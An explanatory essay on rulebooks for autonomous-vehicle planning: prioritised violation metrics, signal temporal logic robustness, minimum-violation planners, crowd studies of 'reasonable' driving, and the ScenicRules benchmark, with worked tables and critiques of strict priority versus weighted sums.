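In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the rulebook method they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a *violation metric*, a function r that gives every possible outcome x a number r(x) ≥ 0, where zero means full compliance. An outcome is the whole course of events, including how everyone else on the road moves.

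Nothing in a rulebook counts as impossible or forbidden. If every outcome is terrible, the car is still supposed to pick the least terrible one, so the metrics have to remain informative after a rule has been broken. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a speed limit of 45 kilometres an hour. The simplest metric is 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. Better ones count the seconds spent above the limit, or multiply those seconds by the largest excess. These are the results for two invented drives:

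| Drive | 0/1 metric | Seconds above the limit | Seconds × largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 48 km/h, above the limit for 5 seconds | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Up to 65 km/h, above the limit for 3 seconds | 1 | 3 | 60 |

Under the 0/1 metric, once a car has exceeded the limit, slowing down does not reduce its violation. Counting the seconds spent over the limit fixes this but still ranks the drive at 65 as the better of the two, and only the last metric ranks it as worse. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so halving the speed of an unavoidable impact cuts the violation to about a quarter.

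The order of priority may be incomplete. One rule can rank above another, two rules can have equal rank, or their relation can be left open. The rulebook then ranks outcomes as follows:

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ of higher priority with r′(x) < r′(y)

In words, x may do worse than y on some rule only if it does better on a more important one.

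Suppose an obstacle stands in a self-driving car's lane and the car has four possible trajectories. Trajectory a runs up against the obstacle, and b squeezes past it inside the lane. Trajectories c and d both cross the lane boundary to pass it with plenty of room, but d takes a longer route.

| Trajectory | Blocked | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
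| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rule against being blocked has the highest priority and the rule about length has the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them and are not ranked against each other. Trajectory a is worse than all the others because each of them does better on the most important rule. Trajectory c is better than d because it does better on length and the two are otherwise equal. Trajectory b is neither better nor worse than c or d, since it does worse than both on clearance but better on lane keeping, and all three do equally well on the rule against being blocked.

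Censi and colleagues see these gaps as an advantage, because a regulator can decide what matters and leave the rest to manufacturers. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the full order from best to worst is c, d, b, a. If lane keeping ranks higher, the order is b, c, d, a. In nuTonomy's planning experiments, the car crossed the lane boundary to give a stationary vehicle more room when clearance ranked higher, and stayed in its lane and passed close to the vehicle when lane keeping did.

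Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change to a rulebook preserve every strict preference: ranking two rules whose order was left open, merging two rules of equal rank into one (by adding them up, for example), and adding a new rule below all the others. A country could therefore adopt an international rulebook and refine it for local roads. A new rule inserted higher up, however, can overturn any preference that rests on the rules below it.

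The rulebooks in nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Writing that many rules is a lot of work, but they would fall into roughly a dozen priority groups, and only the groups have to be ranked.

### Choosing a crash by fault

In one of nuTonomy's experiments, the ego vehicle could not avoid a crash. It was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, both moving slowly towards it. One was in its correct lane, opposite the ego vehicle's, and the other was driving the wrong way in the ego vehicle's lane. The researchers limited braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, so the ego vehicle needed 12.9 metres to stop.

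Under a single collision rule, with violations measured by impact speed, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. The researchers then split the rule in two and made it more important to avoid collisions that would be the car's fault than collisions caused by others. With this change, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

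There are reasons to favour this. The driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong, and traffic would be harder to predict if cars swerved into other lanes whenever doing so made a crash slightly milder. The difference in impact speed was also small in this experiment. By the figures above, the ego vehicle would hit the wrong-way vehicle at about 15 kilometres an hour. If swerving made its path half a metre longer, it would hit the vehicle in the opposite lane at about 14.

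But the ranking would give the same answer if the figures were 60 and 5. Under a strict priority, even the gentlest collision for which the car is at fault is worse than the most violent one caused by someone else. The car would choose a crash that severely injures its passengers over one that only dents a door but for which its owner would be blamed. Censi and colleagues write that the example fully captures the idea of RSS, but it captures the emphasis on fault and omits the safe distances and responses that RSS defines to keep cars out of such situations.

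A designer could rank harm to people first and fault below it, which fits the illustrative hierarchy in the same paper. Fault would then decide only between crashes that do exactly equal harm. If harm is measured on a continuous scale, exact ties almost never happen, so the fault rule would have almost no effect.

### A signed margin for every formula

Violation metrics needn't be invented one by one. *Signal temporal logic* extends temporal logic to measured quantities and clock time. For instance, Mehdipour and colleagues use it to state that a car's speed stays below the limit throughout a scenario of length T. Every formula in this logic has a *robustness*, a signed margin that is positive if the behaviour satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. A few rules determine it:

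- For a condition such as "speed at most 50", the robustness is 50 minus the speed.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose a car must always drive at 50 kilometres an hour or less and always keep at least 20 metres from the car ahead:

| Time (seconds) | Speed (km/h) | Margin | Gap (metres) | Margin |
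|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 4 | 26 | 6 |
| 1 | 48 | 2 | 23 | 3 |
| 2 | 53 | −3 | 21 | 1 |
| 3 | 49 | 1 | 19 | −1 |

The speed rule has a robustness of −3 and the gap rule has a robustness of −1, so joining them with "and" gives a robustness of −3. Halder and colleagues turn robustness into a violation metric by dropping the sign of negative values and replacing positive values with zero. The car in the table therefore violates the speed rule by 3 and the gap rule by 1. The scores that guide falsification work the same way.

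The robustness of an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment, so it can hide important differences between plans. Suppose two overtaking plans each take the car one metre out of its lane, but the car returns in only one of them. Both plans have a robustness of −1. Measuring only how long a violation lasts is no better. In a simulated intersection, a planner that used this measure drove the car off the road to let an ambulance pass and never returned it to its lane.

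Halder and colleagues combine the two measures by multiplying the share of the planning period spent in violation by a weight and adding the result to the distance. With a weight of 2, being one metre out of the lane for half the period counts as about 1 + 2 × ½ = 2, and for the whole period as about 3. Someone has to choose the weight, which determines whether the car takes a brief, large violation over a long, slight one.

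### Planning for the smallest violation

When no trajectory satisfies every rule, *minimum-violation planning* searches for the one that ranks best. Halder and colleagues describe a setup in which an ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory with no violations, and another program may then try to repair its result. The minimum-violation planner takes over only if both fail, which can happen because someone else has broken a rule, the rules are too strict or an assumption was wrong.

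There are several ways to carry out the search. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) starts with the rules as hard constraints and relaxes them step by step according to their priority. Another method minimises the violation of the most important rule, then holds that value fixed while it minimises the violation of the next rule, and so on. It solves one problem per rule, each more constrained than the last.

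The April 2026 method by Halder and colleagues solves a single problem instead. It sorts each violation into a few levels of severity and packs the levels into one whole number. In their running example, a vehicle has broken down in the ego vehicle's lane, and three rules apply, in this order: don't collide, make progress, and stay in the lane. Collision has levels 0 and 1, lack of progress has levels 0 to 6, and leaving the lane has levels 0 to 3. The score is

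32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + leaving the lane

The multipliers preserve the priorities. Leaving the lane adds at most 3, less than one level of progress, and the two lower rules together add at most 27, less than a collision adds.

| Plan | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass but stay out of the lane | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
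| Pass, get furthest ahead and stay out of the lane | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane and make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The planner chooses the plan with the lowest score, so the car passes the broken-down vehicle and returns to its lane. A binary specification could not distinguish between the five plans, since they all break a rule, but here each gets a different score.

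Halder and colleagues tested the planner with twelve ranked rules on 1,750 simulated scenarios. The planner took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the method that optimises one rule after another. That method also failed to find a solution in 51.3 per cent of scenarios. Where both succeeded, their solutions were almost equally good.

These results concern planning and don't prove that the car is safe. The planner draws random samples of steering and acceleration, so it can miss the best trajectory, and it predicts that every other vehicle will hold its speed. Halder and colleagues want a human operator or an automatic verification system to approve each rule-breaking plan before the car carries it out. Without approval, the car follows a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. They haven't yet tested the method on a real car, which would travel more than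 five metres in 0.38 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour.

### Comparing the rankings with people's judgement

A ranking can be consistent even if nobody would accept it. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared a rulebook with the opinions of 65 people who had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. The researchers, most of them at the self-driving company Motional, simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios. They showed the participants pairs of videos of drives through the same scenario and asked which drive was more reasonable, collecting 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs.

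Experts had written the rulebook, which has 14 rules, without seeing these data. It left 118 pairs unranked, mostly because it gives no priority between leaving too little room on the left and too little on the right. It agreed with the crowd on 78.9 per cent of the rest. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the median participant agreed with the crowd 84.1 per cent of the time. (Participants have a slight advantage, since their own answers help to determine the crowd's verdict.)

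Participants often disagreed with one another, so no rulebook could match everyone's choices. More than 90 per cent of them chose the same drive in only 763 of the pairs, and in 180 the larger group made up at most 60 per cent. But people sometimes had a clear preference where the rulebook ranked neither drive above the other. In one pair that differed in the room left on each side, 11 of 14 participants chose the same drive.

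Only about 4 per cent of the drives broke no rule, and the average drive broke four. A binary specification that required all 14 rules to hold would have failed nearly every drive. The researchers chose scenarios that force trade-offs and did not intend the drives as examples of safe driving, so these figures don't show how often real driving breaks a rule.

The videos also limit what the study can establish. They showed sunny weather, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Viewers could not always tell whether the car had hit something, and Helou and colleagues note that speed and comfort are hard to judge in a simulation. Even a perfect match would show only that the ranking fits what people find reasonable on a screen, which may differ from what keeps them safe.

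### When the wording of a rule changes the result

*ScenicRules*, published in February 2026, is a benchmark for testing driving policies against ranked rules. It has 19 rules, 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents. The near-accidents come from collision reports that companies filed in California. A language model converted these reports into simulation programs, usually with minor corrections by the researchers.

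Nineteen rules allow more than 10³⁵ orders of priority, so Chang and colleagues sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups. These include critical safety, keeping to the road, and passenger comfort. The order can change with the circumstances. For an ambulance on duty, making progress may rank above driving on the correct side of the road.

They also tested their rulebook on the judgements that Helou and colleagues had collected, leaving out progress and comfort, which those data don't cover. Its rankings matched the crowd's on 80.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 78.4 per cent for the older rulebook (with a small trained model to settle its unranked pairs) and 82.3 per cent for a less transparent model trained on the judgements. Giving every scenario its own order of priority raised their rulebook's figure to about 86 per cent. That gain may be inflated, because the program apparently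 chose each order using the same judgements on which it was scored.

In one scenario where the usual order failed, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The rulebook ranked swerving highest because it left the most room, and its metric measured only distance, not who had closed it. Most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

Chang and colleagues then rewrote some of their rules without changing the priorities:

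| Change | Agreement with the crowd | Pairs with a different preference | Pairs decided by a different rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | – | – |
| Add up all shortfalls in clearance, not just the largest | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Define "front", "left" and "right" by the car's heading, not its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Require only the car's centre to be on the correct side of the road | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

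Chang and colleagues conclude that the exact wording has a significant effect on evaluations. The effect on the final preference is modest, since even the largest change altered it in only about 4 per cent of the 1,682 pairs. The effect on the reasons is larger, since redefining "front", "left" and "right" changed the deciding rule in about 15 per cent of pairs. That would matter to an investigator asking why a car acted as it did.

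Violation scores can also contain mistakes. In the printed table of rules, the score for time to collision with other vehicles is based on acceleration, apparently copied from the rule above it.

Finally, the researchers used falsification to test two simple driving policies, one with hand-written rules and one trained by trial and error. Besides counting the runs that broke any rule, they calculated an *error value* for each run. This gives every broken rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules with lower priority, and scales the total so that breaking everything scores 1. These are the results without pedestrians or cyclists:

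| Scenarios | Policy | Runs that broke a rule | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Hand-written | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Common | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Near-accident | Hand-written | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Near-accident | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 |

In the near-accidents, the two policies fail almost equally often, but the hand-written one's error value is nearly twice as high. In the common scenarios, the learned policy fails far more often, yet the average error values are close, so its additional violations must mostly concern less important rules. The error value is still crude because it doesn't reflect how badly a run breaks each rule.

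### A millimetre against a hundred metres

Under strict priority, any difference on a more important rule, however small, outweighs every difference on less important ones. Halder and colleagues give an example in which one plan scores 3.005 on the more important of two rules and 100 on the other, while a second plan scores 3.006 and 2. Lower scores are better, so the first plan wins. If the first rule measured missing clearance in metres and the second measured metres driven on the wrong side of the road, the car would drive 98 more metres on the wrong side to gain one millimetre of clearance.

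Sorting violations into levels prevents this only within a level. Suppose a new level of speeding begins at 5 kilometres an hour over the limit. Excesses of 1 and 4.9 then count as equal, but 4.9 and 5.1 differ by a whole level, which outweighs everything of lower priority. Coarse levels also lose information. In their tests, Halder and colleagues gave collisions, the subject of the most important rule, only two levels, so the planner treated a crash at 5 kilometres an hour and one at 50 as equally bad.

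Ranked rules can also leave a car stuck. Collin and colleagues rank clearance first, staying in the lane second and arriving quickly third, then consider a self-driving car that comes up behind a parked one. If the lane is wide enough, the car passes. If it is too narrow, stopping breaks only the lowest-ranked rule, so the ranking resolves the conflict from the Singapore handbooks by making the car wait indefinitely.

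One proposal is to let the required clearance depend on speed, so that the car can creep past an obstacle. That would help in a slightly narrow lane, but the car would still be stuck in the 3.5-metre lane of the Singapore example. In the example by Halder and colleagues, progress ranks above lane keeping, so the car drives around the obstacle.

### Units and exchange rates

Nobody can say how many kilometres per hour of speeding are as bad as one metre of missing clearance. In the robustness example, the speed rule had the worst margin, −3, with speed measured in kilometres per hour. If the speed in the same drive is measured in metres per second, that margin becomes −0.83, and the gap rule, at −1, becomes the worse violation.

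Strict priority avoids this problem between rules of different rank because it never trades one against the other, but the problem returns wherever someone adds rules together. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave equal rank to a rule about changing lanes too near an intersection, measured in metres, and a rule about turning, measured as an angle. They added the two using a weighting constant, and changing that constant changed the car's path. Halder and colleagues set the levels for each rule by hand because the quantities differ so much, and they leave an automatic method to future work.

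A designer therefore has to choose between a strict order, in which a millimetre can outweigh a hundred metres, and a sum, which requires somebody to decide what a metre is worth in seconds, degrees or risk of injury. Halder and colleagues warn that suitable weights vary from one scenario to the next.

### Who decides, and what counts as good enough

Writing a rulebook means deciding whose interests come first. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Few people outside the car would choose that order, and they could at least object to it if the rulebook were published.

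Censi and colleagues argue that national and even global regulation, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability, following an informed public debate. They would put human safety at the top and leave the order of everything else open to discussion. Collin and colleagues note that a 2019 Singapore standard already advises developers to use a hierarchy of rules to handle conflicts in the law. Surveys like the one by Helou and colleagues could inform the public debate but can't replace it, since the participants often disagreed and none of them was in the pedestrian's position.

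A regulator also has to decide whether a car may drive at all. Ranking the available outcomes isn't enough for this, because even the best one may be unacceptable. Approval therefore needs a threshold, and Collin and colleagues suggest setting an acceptable degree of violation for each rule. In their example, a trajectory might pass if it never breaks the rules on clearance and lane keeping, however late the car arrives.

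A threshold turns the graded rule back into a pass-or-fail rule, but a more useful one because it allows small violations. Engineers can try to prove, for example, that the car never crosses the line by more than 30 centimetres. They would still have to justify the 30 centimetres, and a fixed limit can conflict with other rules, such as when the car has to cross the line by 40 centimetres to get around a fallen rider.

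*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) offers a test that adapts to the situation. As Mehdipour and colleagues describe it, a trajectory fails if the car had an alternative that would have broken only less important rules. A car that crosses a solid line passes if it had no other way to avoid a person, but fails if it crossed to save ten seconds and the line ranks above punctuality. An examiner can show that a car failed by finding one better trajectory, but can show that it passed only by ruling out every alternative.

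The result also depends on how far back the examiner looks for alternatives, as it did for the Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.
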